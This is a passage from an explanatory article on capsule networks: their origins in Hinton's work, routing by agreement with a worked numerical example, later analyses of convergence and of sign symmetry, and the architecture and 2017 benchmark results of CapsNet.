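# Capsule Networks and Neural Architectures with Modules Fixed Before Training

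## What a capsule is, and what it means to fix modules before training

A capsule network is an artificial neural network, built mainly to recognize objects in images, in which the designer sorts the neurons into small groups, called capsules, before training starts. Each capsule produces a short list of numbers, which the designer hopes will learn to describe one object or part of an object, including whether it is present and its position, size and orientation. The idea comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. *Transforming Auto-encoders* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang, 2011) set out the concept, and *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced CapsNet, the version most later work starts from.

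Capsule networks are one of several architectures whose designers decide before training how to divide the network into parts. Another is the mixture of experts, which sends each input to a few of its subnetworks. These architectures interest interpretability researchers because the parts might learn to do different jobs.

### Neurons, convolution and pooling

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to give one output, called its activity. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel on the outputs of the layer below. In an image-recognition network, pixels go into the bottom layer and an answer such as "face" comes out of the top layer.

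Training sets the network's weights. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this many times turns random weights into useful ones. In ordinary training, nobody chooses what any single neuron will detect.

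A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a vertical-edge detector, for example, has identical copies everywhere. Pooling layers sit between the layers of detectors. Max-pooling, the common kind, divides the grid of activities into small patches and passes on only the largest activity in each. With two-by-two patches, four possible positions of a feature become one. After three rounds, a single output covers 64 positions, and the output alone does not show which of them held the feature. Hinton (2013) conceded in *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously* that overlapping the patches "helps a bit".

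If the mouth and the left eye swap places in a picture of a face, the detectors for eyes, nose and mouth all still respond because the parts are the same. However, pooling has blurred the arrangement of those parts by the time the upper layers combine them into a face. A swap this crude may still leave a trace in the upper layers, but finer differences are more likely to be lost. Hinton and colleagues used the harder example of telling one person from another, which depends on the exact spatial relationship between features such as the nose and the mouth.

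A representation is invariant to a change in the input if it stays the same, and equivariant if it changes in a predictable way. If a face moves ten pixels to the right in an image, the label "face" should be invariant, while the coordinates of the nose should be equivariant, with the horizontal one increasing by ten. Convolution by itself is equivariant to shifts, because the pattern of activities shifts with the image. *Week 5 Lecture*, a set of student notes on a course by Hinton, presents this as a correction to a common belief and attributes the small amount of invariance in convolutional networks to pooling.

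Hinton called invariance in the neural activities "a silly goal". The final label has to ignore viewpoint, but the intermediate neurons do not, and they need the information that pooling discards. He also objected that convolution copies a detector only across positions, a complaint that Sabour and colleagues later developed. Covering rotation, scale and shear in the same way takes either a grid of copies or a training set that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. His 2013 lecture slides concluded that convolutional networks were "doomed". That forecast did badly, and the 2017 paper itself describes convolutional networks as the dominant approach to object recognition.

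### Why a capsule outputs both presence and pose

In the 2011 definition, a capsule learns to recognize one kind of visual entity over a limited range of viewing conditions. It outputs the probability that the entity is present and a set of instantiation parameters, which may include lighting and deformation as well as pose (the entity's position, size and orientation relative to the viewer). When a capsule works as intended, the probability is invariant within that range and the pose is equivariant. CapsNet encodes the probability and the instantiation parameters in one vector, whose length represents the probability and whose direction represents the parameters.

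Both are useful because poses allow a strict test of whether parts form a whole. In a simple example, the pose is just a position, measured in pixels from the bottom left corner. One capsule finds a mouth at (50, 30) and another finds a nose at (50, 50). The weights encode two fixed facts about faces, that the centre of a face is 25 pixels above the mouth and 5 pixels above the nose. Both parts therefore predict a face centred at (50, 55), and their agreement is evidence that a face is there. If the mouth is where the left eye should be, at (35, 65), it predicts a centre at (35, 90) while the nose still predicts (50, 55), so the test fails. If the original picture shifts 20 pixels to the right, both predictions become (70, 55) and the test still succeeds.

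Rotation and size need matrices in place of pairs of numbers, but the logic carries over. Let M and N be the observed poses of mouth and nose, and let K and L be learned matrices that relate each of them to the face. The test is whether

M · K ≈ N · L.

A change of viewpoint multiplies M and N on the left by the same matrix, so the two sides still agree. K and L encode the shape of faces and do not depend on the viewpoint, which affects only the activities M and N. Computer graphics programs use the same matrices in the opposite direction, computing where each part should appear from the pose of the whole object, which is why Hinton describes vision as inverse graphics. In principle, a network that has learned K and L from upright faces should recognize tilted ones without further training.

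A capsule cannot describe two noses at once, because the numbers in a pose are linked only by coming from the same capsule. Hinton and colleagues admitted that this is a serious weakness and suggested giving the lowest capsules very small regions to cover. Sabour and colleagues explicitly assumed that, at any location, the image contains at most one instance of the entity a capsule represents. Both groups cite crowding, the difficulty people have with closely spaced shapes, as a sign that human vision may have a similar limit.

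### From mental images to transforming auto-encoders

Hinton's interest in parts and wholes began with human vision. In *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery*, Hinton (1979) asked people to imagine a wire cube standing on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above it, and to point to the remaining corners. Only one of more than twenty people, many of them vision researchers, got it right. Most assumed that four corners remained, and often placed them in a horizontal square, but there are six, in a zigzag ring. Hinton proposed that people store a structural description of an object rather than a picture they can turn at will. This description is a hierarchy of parts, each with its own top and bottom, and the usual one for a cube doesn't help when a diagonal becomes the vertical. The demonstrations were informal, as he acknowledged. They make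 his account of human imagery plausible but don't show whether an artificial network would benefit from the same scheme.

A hierarchy of this kind resembles a parse tree, the diagram linguists use to divide a sentence into phrases and phrases into words. In vision, the scene is at the top of the tree, with objects below it, then their parts, and then the parts of those parts. In *Learning to Parse Images* (1999), Hinton, Ghahramani and Teh built probabilistic models around such trees. Their central rule was that each part has a single parent, because in a picture of opaque objects a part belongs to at most one object. They trained a small model on single handwritten digits from four classes, then tested it on 120 images of two overlapping digits. The model made errors on 21.7% of the images, and one of the authors made errors on 19.2% in the same test. The result was encouraging for a hard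 task, but the version they tested left out the variables for pose.

The same paper discusses a neural network that Zemel, Mozer and Hinton proposed in 1990. That network already represented poses in its activities and part-whole relationships in its weights, but it lacked a good procedure for inferring a hierarchy from an image.

A neural network has to represent a different parse tree for each image using the same set of neurons. An ordinary computer program would set aside memory for each node of the tree. A neural network cannot set aside neurons this way, because what a neuron does depends on its weights, which cannot change completely from one image to the next. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) gives this as the motivation for capsules. The designer permanently reserves a group of neurons, called a capsule, for each possible type of part in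 each region of the image. For any given image, a few capsules become active and link up into a tree. Sabour and colleagues compare forming this tree within the fixed network to carving a sculpture from a rock.

By 2021 Hinton thought this solution "rather cumbersome", and his main objection was to fixing types in advance. Fixing them means deciding, for example, whether a car headlight and an eye are the same type of part. If one capsule handles both, its activity cannot indicate whether the whole is a car or a face, but if each has its own capsule, the network cannot make use of the similar way they relate to their wholes. It can also be unclear which tree of parts and wholes is correct. *Modern GLOM* (2026), which develops the alternative design Hinton proposed in 2021, points out that hierarchies are less well defined in images than in sentences. The paper defined its own five-level hierarchy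 for faces because existing datasets offered three levels at most.

None of this can start until the lowest capsules turn pixels into poses, and no one had labels for the poses of parts. The transforming auto-encoder of 2011 was an answer to that problem. In its simplest form it works on pairs of images, the second a shifted copy of the first:

1. Each capsule receives the first image and computes a horizontal position x, a vertical position y and a probability p that its entity is present.
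2. The network adds the known shift to x and y.
3. From the new position, each capsule generates a contribution to an output image, scaled by p so that inactive capsules add nothing.
4. Training compares the summed output with the real shifted image and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

The network can reproduce the shifted image only if x and y behave as true coordinates. Hinton and colleagues trained 30 such capsules on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. They found that x and y changed by the right amounts when the digit moved. With nine outputs per capsule, arranged as a 3 × 3 matrix, the method also handled rotation, scaling and shearing. In preliminary experiments, 900 capsules learned to redraw computer-generated cars from new viewpoints.

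In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the network the transformation, as two numbers for a shift or a matrix for anything more complicated. They defended this by analogy with eye movements, where the brain has its own information about how the retinal image is about to move. The networks had only one level of capsules, so the test of whether parts agree on a whole was proposed but not carried out. CapsNet removed the need for external matrices and added routing by agreement, an iterative procedure for choosing which higher capsule receives each lower capsule's output.

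The 2011 training method forces a capsule's x and y outputs to be the coordinates of something, but it does not determine whether that something is a loop, a stroke or a fragment without a name. "Transforming Auto-encoders" presents this freedom as an advantage, since nobody has to specify the parts. But it leaves to chance what each capsule represents, which matters most to anyone who wants to interpret the capsules.

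### Modules in the wiring and modules in the function

A capsule is one kind of module. A module is a group of neurons treated as a unit, whether a designer drew its boundary or an analyst found it later. The meaning of modularity is less settled. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) write that, as with beauty in art, "nobody can say exactly what it means". *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines it through patterns of connection, whereas He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the word to systems in which particular functions clearly use particular components. These two definitions describe different properties, so each property needs its own name.

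Structural modularity is the degree to which connections run within groups of neurons rather than between them. The usual measure, Q, is the share of all connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the connections were shuffled at random. Suppose a network has two equal groups, with every possible connection inside each group and a tenth of the possible connections between them. About 91% of its connections fall inside a group, compared with 50% expected by chance, so Q is about 0.41. The maximum for two equal groups is 0.5.

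Functional specialization is the degree to which a module does one identifiable part of the task and other modules do not. It is harder to measure than structure because the wiring diagram does not show it. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria, under which a module should carry out a sub-function of a larger one, respond only to certain kinds of input, have limited access to information elsewhere, and be possible to damage without harming the other modules. The last criterion suggests ablation, which means disabling a component and observing what the network loses. He et al. explain why neuroscientists prefer to do this in pairs. If damage to A impairs task X but not Y, and damage to B impairs Y but not X, the two results together are much stronger evidence of separate functions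 than either alone.

Capsules fit the structural definition awkwardly. In the transforming auto-encoder, they stay separate until the output. In CapsNet, every capsule in the final layer receives input from every capsule in the layer below, and neurons in the same capsule have no direct connections to one another, so Q would not identify the capsules as modules. The capsules are instead defined by how the network handles their outputs. It treats the numbers from one capsule as a vector, multiplies them by a shared matrix and scales them up or down together.

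Researchers can obtain modules in three ways. They can fix them in the architecture, as capsule networks and mixtures of experts do. They can leave the architecture more open and encourage modules during training, for example by penalizing certain connections, or by giving neurons positions in space and penalizing long connections. Or they can train a network in the ordinary way and then look for groups of neurons, using either the network's weights or its responses to inputs. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for interpreting networks from the inside, covers all three and reports that searches after training had very limited success. Fixing modules in advance avoids the search because the groups are known from the start.

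Modules appeal to people who want to understand networks for the same reason they appeal to engineers generally. Räuker and colleagues describe this as being able to understand a model by analyzing its parts separately. A fault could then be traced to one module and repaired without changing the others. Capsules were supposed to offer something more specific, because each would represent a nameable thing. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reaches a negative verdict, but it describes the hope for interpretable, debuggable models whose parse trees might connect deep learning with symbolic AI.

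All of this depends on the modules having distinct functions, which fixing their boundaries before training does not guarantee. Gradient descent lowers the loss whether or not the modules specialize. If the loss falls faster when three capsules jointly detect mouths and a fourth responds to both mouths and wheels, training will produce that arrangement. An analyst who then treats the fourth as "the mouth capsule" will misunderstand the network, and the tidy diagram will make the mistake hard to notice. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites work in which systems of parallel modules performed well when the modules specialized, but training the whole system on its final task was not enough to make them specialize.

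## Routing by agreement, step by step

CapsNet's designers fixed the boundaries of its capsules before training, but the network recomputes the strength of the links between capsules for every image. Routing by agreement sets how much of each lower capsule's output goes to each capsule in the layer above. It compares the predictions that lower capsules make about a possible whole and strengthens the links whose predictions match. The strongest links make up the parse tree, so the hope that capsules will represent parts and wholes depends largely on this procedure.

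### The algorithm

Sabour and colleagues describe routing between two neighbouring layers. Below, i stands for a capsule in the lower layer and j for a possible parent of i in the higher layer.

Capsule i has an output vector uᵢ. Multiplying it by a matrix Wᵢⱼ gives a vote, which is capsule i's prediction of what the output of capsule j should be:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

For a mouth capsule and a face capsule, the matrix would ideally encode where a mouth sits in a face. Every pair of capsules has its own matrix. CapsNet has 1,152 primary capsules with eight numbers each and ten final capsules, one per digit, with 16 numbers each, so it needs 11,520 matrices with about 1.5 million weights in total. A capsule whose entity is absent should have a short output vector, so its votes are also short and have little effect.

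The coupling coefficient cᵢⱼ is the share of capsule i's output that goes to capsule j. The network calculates it from a running score bᵢⱼ, called a logit, using the softmax function:

cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible parents, so each lower capsule's shares are positive and add up to one. In CapsNet, all logits start at zero, so each of the ten digit capsules initially gets a share of one tenth.

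The total input to capsule j is the sum of its votes, weighted by these shares:

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ

Votes that point the same way reinforce each other in this sum, and opposite votes cancel. The squashing function then turns the total into the capsule's output:

vⱼ = (‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)) · (sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖)

Here ‖sⱼ‖ is the length of sⱼ. The first factor sets the output's length, and the second keeps the direction of sⱼ. The output's length is always below one, so it can serve as a probability. Inputs of length 0.1, 1 and 3 give outputs of length 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9.

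Finally, the network measures how well each vote agrees with the output it helped to produce, and adds the result to the logit:

aᵢⱼ = ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ

bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + aᵢⱼ

The dot is the scalar product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The procedure then applies the softmax to the new logits to begin another pass. After a fixed number of passes, vⱼ is final.

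Training sets the matrices Wᵢⱼ and the weights of the convolutional layers below. It could also set the starting values of the logits, which would then represent how likely two capsules are to belong together before the network sees the image. Sabour and colleagues found equal starting values sufficient for MNIST. The network computes the outputs, votes, couplings and final logits anew for each image. The designer chooses the number of passes.

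Each routing pass consists of smooth operations, so gradient descent can train the matrices through the passes as if they were extra layers. The routing itself must not change the matrices. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) explains that a procedure free to adjust them could make all votes agree by setting every matrix to zero. Training instead adjusts them to reduce the loss on the network's final output, which avoids the trivial solution but does not force the votes to describe the poses of real parts. *Learning with Capsules*, a survey by De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022), notes that nothing constrains the learned poses to be interpretable geometric quantities.

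### A worked example

Suppose three lower capsules have two possible parents, A and B, and cast these votes:

| Lower capsule | Vote for A | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, −0.1) | (0, 1) |

The votes for A nearly coincide, while those for B point in three different directions. All logits start at zero, so every coupling is 0.5.

In the first pass, the total input to A is (1.45, 0), half the sum of its votes. Its squared length is 2.10, so the output has length 2.10 / 3.10 = 0.68. For B, the first two votes cancel and the total is (0, 0.5), which gives an output of length 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20.

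The first capsule's vote for A has a scalar product of 0.68 with A's output, and its vote for B has a scalar product of 0 with B's output. These two products become its logits. Its new coupling to A is exp(0.68) / (exp(0.68) + exp(0)), or about 0.66, which leaves 0.34 for B. The same calculation gives couplings to A of 0.65 for the second capsule and 0.62 for the third.

In the second pass, the total input to A grows to about (1.86, 0.00) and its output to 0.78. The total input to B is (−0.02, 0.38), and its output shrinks to 0.13. Routing adds the agreements from this pass to the earlier ones. The first capsule's logit for A therefore increases by 0.78, from 0.68 to 1.45 (the figures are rounded), and its coupling to A rises to 0.81.

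| Pass | Couplings to A (capsules 1, 2, 3) | Length of A | Length of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.66, 0.65, 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Agreement depends on the length of a parent's output as well as its direction. The third capsule's vote for B points in exactly the same direction as B's first output, while its vote for A is slightly out of line with A's. The capsule still shifts towards A, because A's output is more than three times as long. A parent that is ahead after the first pass therefore has an advantage even with capsules that fit its rival slightly better.

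### Why agreement is evidence for a whole

Matching votes from a mouth and a nose are evidence of a face only if they are unlikely to match by chance. Chance matches quickly become less likely as the number of values in each vote grows. For example, if unrelated votes scatter evenly and two values count as matching when they fall in the same tenth of their range, two votes with one value each match by chance one time in ten, while two votes with six values each match one time in a million.

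Hinton and colleagues call this high-dimensional coincidence filtering. In their account, a capsule compares several incoming predictions with one another, whereas an ordinary neuron compares one incoming pattern with its stored weights.

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the votes are independent, which they aren't in CapsNet. Neighbouring primary capsules respond to overlapping patches of the image, and training adjusts all the matrices together to activate the right digit. Agreement is still evidence, but weaker than the arithmetic implies.

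Hinton and colleagues also criticized the 2017 measure of agreement, the scalar product. For vectors of fixed length, it depends on the cosine of the angle between them, which barely changes when the angle is small. The cosine is 0.985 at ten degrees and 0.996 at five, so the procedure hardly distinguishes a good match from an excellent one. Their 2018 design, EM routing, instead measures how tightly the votes cluster.

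### How parents compete for a part

The softmax applies a soft version of the 1999 parsing model's rule that each part has a single parent. Raising a lower capsule's coupling to one parent lowers its couplings to others. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) calls this the single-parent constraint and reads the parse tree from the couplings at the end of routing.

Competition between digit capsules should help the network interpret overlapping digits. The loop of an 8 resembles a 0, so capsules that detect the loop may vote for both digits. If other strokes support the 8, the 8 capsule's output vector becomes longer, and the loop capsules send more of their output to it and less to the 0 capsule. Statisticians call this explaining away, because once one cause accounts for the evidence, there is less reason to believe in another. Sabour and colleagues show an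 image of an overlapping 8 and 1 in which the loop did not activate the 0. Max-pooling has no comparable mechanism, since it receives no feedback from the layer above.

Hinton and colleagues describe routing as attention in reverse. The possible parents compete for each input, whereas in a language model's attention mechanism the inputs compete for influence on each output.

The softmax makes every lower capsule distribute its whole output among the available parents, even if it has detected background that belongs to none of them. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Sabour and colleagues found that it helped to add a "none-of-the-above" option to the softmax. The softmax fixes only the total, so a capsule may also split its output between two parents. Whether one parent receives nearly all of the output depends on how long the routing runs.

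### How many passes to run

Sabour and colleagues recommended three passes. On MNIST, after 500 rounds of training, the average change in the logits was 0.007 in the second pass and 0.00001 in the fifth, which they took as a sign of convergence. On CIFAR-10, the training loss fell faster and further with three passes than with one. But they also observed that extra passes increased the network's capacity and tended to make it overfit, fitting the training images at the expense of new ones, so the lower training loss is weak support for choosing three.

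Later tests showed little advantage in using three routing passes rather than two. Nair, Doshi and Keselj (2017), in *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks*, tried one to five passes on four datasets, and two did about as well as three, though their code differed from the published design. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, added a layer of capsules to a larger convolutional network. With CapsNet's routing, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.9% after two passes, 88.4% after three and 86.5% after ten. Fixed equal couplings gave higher accuracy than any of these.

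Paik and colleagues also worked out where routing leads if nobody stops it. Combining the softmax with the update gives the new coupling in terms of the old one:

new cᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ cᵢₖ exp(aᵢₖ)

Each pass multiplies every coupling by a factor that grows with its agreement, then rescales each capsule's couplings to add up to one. Two parents can keep stable shares of the same capsule only if their agreements are exactly equal. Otherwise the parent with the higher agreement gains in every pass, and its longer output raises the agreement further. In practice, one of the capsule's couplings goes to 1 and the others go to 0, which Paik and colleagues call polarization. In the worked example, all three couplings to A exceed 0.99 by the tenth pass.

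In that example, the first capsule's logit for A rises by 0.68, then 0.78, then 0.84, so it is not settling. Sabour and colleagues reported that the average change in the logits shrinks, but that is a poor guide here because an average over thousands of logits can shrink while a few keep growing.

Polarization gives each part a single parent, as a parse tree requires, but a slight advantage for one parent eventually produces the same certainty as an overwhelming one. Paik and colleagues object that this makes the network overconfident about which part belongs to which whole. Stopping after two or three passes preserves some of the uncertainty. On this account, the number of passes controls how sharply the network assigns parts to wholes, not just how long it has to find the right answer.

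### Routing as clustering and as optimization

Routing resembles clustering, which sorts data points into groups. The votes are the points, each parent is the centre of a cluster, and the couplings record how strongly each point belongs to each cluster. Unlike in ordinary clustering, each parent receives its own transformed version of the data. In the worked example, the same three capsules produce votes that are close together for A but scattered for B.

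Clustering methods usually have an objective function, a quantity that every step improves or at least does not worsen. The 2017 procedure did not have one. Hinton and colleagues thought that its squashing function, which they called "unprincipled", ruled out any sensible objective.

One response was to design new routing methods around an objective. In *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) maximized the density of votes around the parents' poses, weighting each vote by its coupling and by the activity of the capsule that cast it. Their procedure alternates between updating the poses and the couplings. It took nearly 40% less time than EM routing, with little loss of accuracy.

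Wang and Liu (2018), in *An Optimization View on Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, looked for the objective behind the original procedure and found part of one. They write each parent's output as a direction dⱼ and a length wⱼ, and show that routing partly minimizes

−Σᵢⱼ wⱼ cᵢⱼ (ûᵢⱼ · dⱼ) + KL(C ‖ C_old)

The first term falls as capsules send more of their output to parents they agree with. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes moving the couplings C away from their values in the previous pass. Minimizing over the directions gives the weighted sum, and minimizing over the couplings gives the softmax with its accumulated logits. The formula doesn't cover how the lengths wⱼ change, because the squashing function sets them.

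Wang and Liu then replaced the penalty with one that favours equal shares, and calculated the lengths only at the end. They tested both versions on images of three simple shapes, which the network had to separate without labels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping, the new version scored 0.82 after three passes and 0.91 after 15, while the original scored 0.65 and 0.88. The original kept improving well beyond three passes, unlike in the classification results, so the best number of passes seems to depend on the task.

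Ye, Li and Shen (2025), in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, supplied the missing part. They show that the 2017 procedure minimizes

Ψ(C) = −Σⱼ ψ(‖sⱼ‖), where ψ(z) = z − arctan z

The derivative of ψ is z² / (1 + z²), which is the length of the squashing function's output when its input has length z. The derivative of Ψ with respect to the coupling cᵢⱼ is therefore −ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ, the negative of the agreement. Adding the agreement to the logit is a step of gradient descent on Ψ, and the softmax converts the logits back into positive shares that sum to one.

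Ye and colleagues prove that each pass lowers Ψ by at least the sum of the squared changes in the couplings. Ψ cannot fall forever because the couplings cannot exceed one, so the changes must shrink towards zero. In the worked example, Ψ is −0.52 in the first pass, −0.80 in the second and −1.12 in the third.

Routing with the squashing function therefore still has an objective, but the objective has an unhelpful shape. Ψ is concave, like a dome, so its lowest point over a region with straight edges is at a corner. The corners of this region are the arrangements in which each lower capsule sends everything to a single parent, so minimizing Ψ favors polarization. The proof also guarantees only a local optimum, so routing may stop at an arrangement worse than another corner, and even the lowest corner need not match the true parts and wholes of the image. In simulations by Ye and colleagues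 with randomly generated votes, the outputs of some parents shrank to zero as the passes continued.

### Why routing cannot tell an input from its negative

*Limitation of Capsule Networks* (Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2021) proves another consequence of the formulas. Suppose the output of every lower capsule changes sign, so that each uᵢ becomes −uᵢ.

1. Every vote changes sign, because Wᵢⱼ(−uᵢ) = −Wᵢⱼuᵢ.
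2. The couplings in the first pass do not depend on the votes, so they stay the same. The total inputs and the squashed outputs therefore change sign but keep their lengths.
3. Each agreement multiplies a reversed vote by a reversed output. The two minus signs cancel, so the logits are the same as before, and so are the couplings for the next pass.
4. The argument repeats for every pass, and then for every layer.

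The final capsules' outputs reverse direction but keep the same length. Length determines the predicted class, so the network gives the same answer for both inputs, whatever weights it has learned. In the worked example, reversing all six votes leaves the lengths at 0.68 and 0.20. Peer and colleagues prove a similar result for EM routing. Neither kind of capsule network is therefore a universal approximator, meaning a network that can approximate any reasonable function if it is large enough.

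If all the votes for a parent rotate by the same angle, the routing does not change, because their lengths and scalar products stay the same. This property suits the purpose of capsules, but it also causes this blind spot. In two dimensions, reversing the sign is a rotation by 180 degrees.

Peer and colleagues tested the result on a task that is trivial for an ordinary network, deciding whether a number between −1 and 1 is negative. They trained 1,200 networks with one to four capsule layers and various sizes, half with the standard routing methods and half with a corrected version. None of the standard networks did better than chance, while the corrected ones solved the task with high accuracy.

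The correction adds a learned constant, called a bias, to the total input of each capsule:

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ + biasⱼ

The bias does not change sign when the votes do, so two inputs whose votes differ only in sign can produce outputs of different lengths. Most neural networks have biases, but the 2017 paper does not mention one in its routing. In a five-layer network, the biases add only 0.07% to the number of parameters.

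The theorem applies to the vectors that enter the first capsule layer, not to the pixels, so it does not mean that CapsNet confuses a photograph with its negative. Peer and colleagues argue that the first layer avoids the problem because the primary capsules output only positive numbers. But Sabour and colleagues describe those capsules as using the squashing function, which preserves negative values. In either case, later capsule layers can receive both a vector and its negative, and Peer and colleagues expected the problem to be worse in deeper networks.

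They tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and smallNORB (toys photographed from many angles). The table gives the accuracy with the 2017 routing.

| Dataset | 4 layers, no bias | 5 layers, no bias | 5 layers, bias | 6 layers, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 9.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
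| SVHN | 92.3% | 6.7% | 91.4% | 87.1% |
| smallNORB | 88.2% | 20.0% | 87.1% | 82.5% |

Without a bias, adding a fifth layer reduces accuracy to the level of guessing or below. The bias clearly prevents this, but the sign symmetry may not be the cause of the failure. A network that confuses some vectors with their negatives should make more mistakes but still learn something. Another possible cause is the squashing function, which shrinks a vector of length 0.1 to 0.01, and one of length 0.01 to 0.0001. After several layers there may be almost no signal left to learn from, and a bias would restore some. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

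Accuracy also declines with depth when the bias is present. On all four datasets, the best result came from a network with two to four layers, so the bias makes deeper capsule networks trainable, but the extra layers do not improve accuracy.

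## The 2017 capsule network and the retests of its accuracy and robustness

The original CapsNet has only two layers of capsules, so it avoided the problems that Peer and colleagues later found in deeper capsule networks. Sabour and colleagues presented it as one fairly simple way to build a capsule network, to show that the idea works and that routing helps. It did well on small images of digits. Other researchers then repeated the tests without routing, or against better-chosen convolutional networks, and most of its advantages shrank or disappeared.

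### From pixels to ten digit capsules

CapsNet takes a grey-scale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, and processes it in three steps:

1. An ordinary convolutional layer applies 256 detectors, each covering 9 × 9 pixels. This gives a 20 × 20 grid with 256 activities at each point.
2. Another 9 × 9 convolution, which moves two grid points at a time, gives a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers at each point. The network divides these numbers into 32 groups of eight and applies the squashing function to each group. The groups are the primary capsules, and there are 32 × 6 × 6 = 1,152 of them.
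3. Routing by agreement combines the primary capsules' votes into an output of 16 numbers for each of the ten digit capsules, and the longest output gives the network's answer.

During training, a decoder also redraws the image from the output of the correct digit capsule. The decoder has three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. The layers have 512, 1,024 and 784 neurons, and the last produces one value per pixel.

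Without the decoder, CapsNet has 6.8 million parameters. About 5.3 million of these are in the convolution that computes the primary capsules, so most of CapsNet is a conventional convolutional network. Most of the remaining parameters are in the voting matrices. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that the primary capsule layer amounts to a convolutional layer with an unusual nonlinear function, squashing, which acts on eight numbers together.

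After two 9 × 9 convolutions, each primary capsule also receives input from a patch of 17 × 17 pixels, more than a third of the image's area. An MNIST digit fits in a box of 20 × 20 pixels, so the patch for a capsule near the middle can cover most of the digit. The capsule could learn to detect a small stroke, but its position in the network doesn't force it to.

### What the designers fixed and what training had to supply

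Sabour and colleagues chose the number of capsules, their sizes and their arrangement in layers. They had the 36 primary capsules of each type, one for each point on the grid, share weights so that the type detects the same pattern everywhere. They also assigned one output capsule to each class. The capsule for 3 represents that digit because the loss function compares the capsule's length with the label "3".

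The labels apply only to the ten digit capsules, and no term in the loss applies directly to the primary capsules. Gradient descent therefore determined what each of the 32 primary capsule types detects, what its eight numbers measure and how it votes. It also determined what the 16 numbers in each digit capsule describe.

Any digit classifier has one output per class, so the fixed meaning of the output capsules is not special to capsule networks. Lower capsules that stand for parts of digits would set CapsNet apart, but the designers left that to training.

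### The margin loss and the reconstruction loss

The margin loss trains the digit capsules to have long outputs for digits that are present and short ones for digits that are absent. For digit class k, it is

Lₖ = Tₖ · max(0, 0.9 − ‖vₖ‖)² + 0.5 · (1 − Tₖ) · max(0, ‖vₖ‖ − 0.1)²

Tₖ is 1 if the digit is in the image and 0 if it isn't, and ‖vₖ‖ is the length of the capsule's output. A capsule incurs no loss if its digit is present and its length is at least 0.9, or if its digit is absent and its length is at most 0.1. Suppose the image shows a 3, the capsule for 3 has length 0.8, the capsule for 5 has length 0.3, and the others are all below 0.1. The total loss is 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.03.

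The factor of 0.5 reduces the weight of absent digits. Nine of the ten digits are absent from a normal image, and without this factor early training would shrink all the outputs. Because each class has its own term, the loss also works for images that contain several different digits, although not for two copies of the same digit.

For the reconstruction loss, the network sets the outputs of the nine wrong digit capsules to zero and passes the result to the decoder. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the redrawn pixels and the real ones, multiplied by 0.0005 so that it does not dominate the margin loss. Because the decoder has only the correct capsule's 16 numbers, they must encode how the digit was written as well as which digit it is. The reconstruction loss is the only part of training that directly rewards a digit capsule for describing its object.

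### The results of 2017

| Test | CapsNet | Convolutional baseline | Parameters, CapsNet | Parameters, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, error | 0.25% | 0.39% | 8.2 million | 35.4 million |
| Two overlapping digits, error | 5.2% | 8.1% | 11.4 million | 24.6 million |
| affNIST, accuracy | 79% | 66% | not stated | described as similar |
| CIFAR-10, error | 10.6% (seven models) | none | not stated | none |

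On MNIST's 10,000 test images, CapsNet's 0.25% error is 25 mistakes and the baseline's 0.39% is 39. Only deeper networks had previously done as well as CapsNet. The baseline had three convolutional layers with 5 × 5 detectors, followed by fully connected layers. Sabour and colleagues designed it to be as accurate as possible on MNIST while using about as much computation as CapsNet.

For the MultiMNIST test, Sabour and colleagues laid one digit on top of another from a different class. The boxes around the two digits overlapped by 80% on average, and an answer counted as correct only if the network identified both digits. The training set had 60 million such images. The comparison was reasonably fair to the baseline, because they widened it step by step until its accuracy stopped improving.

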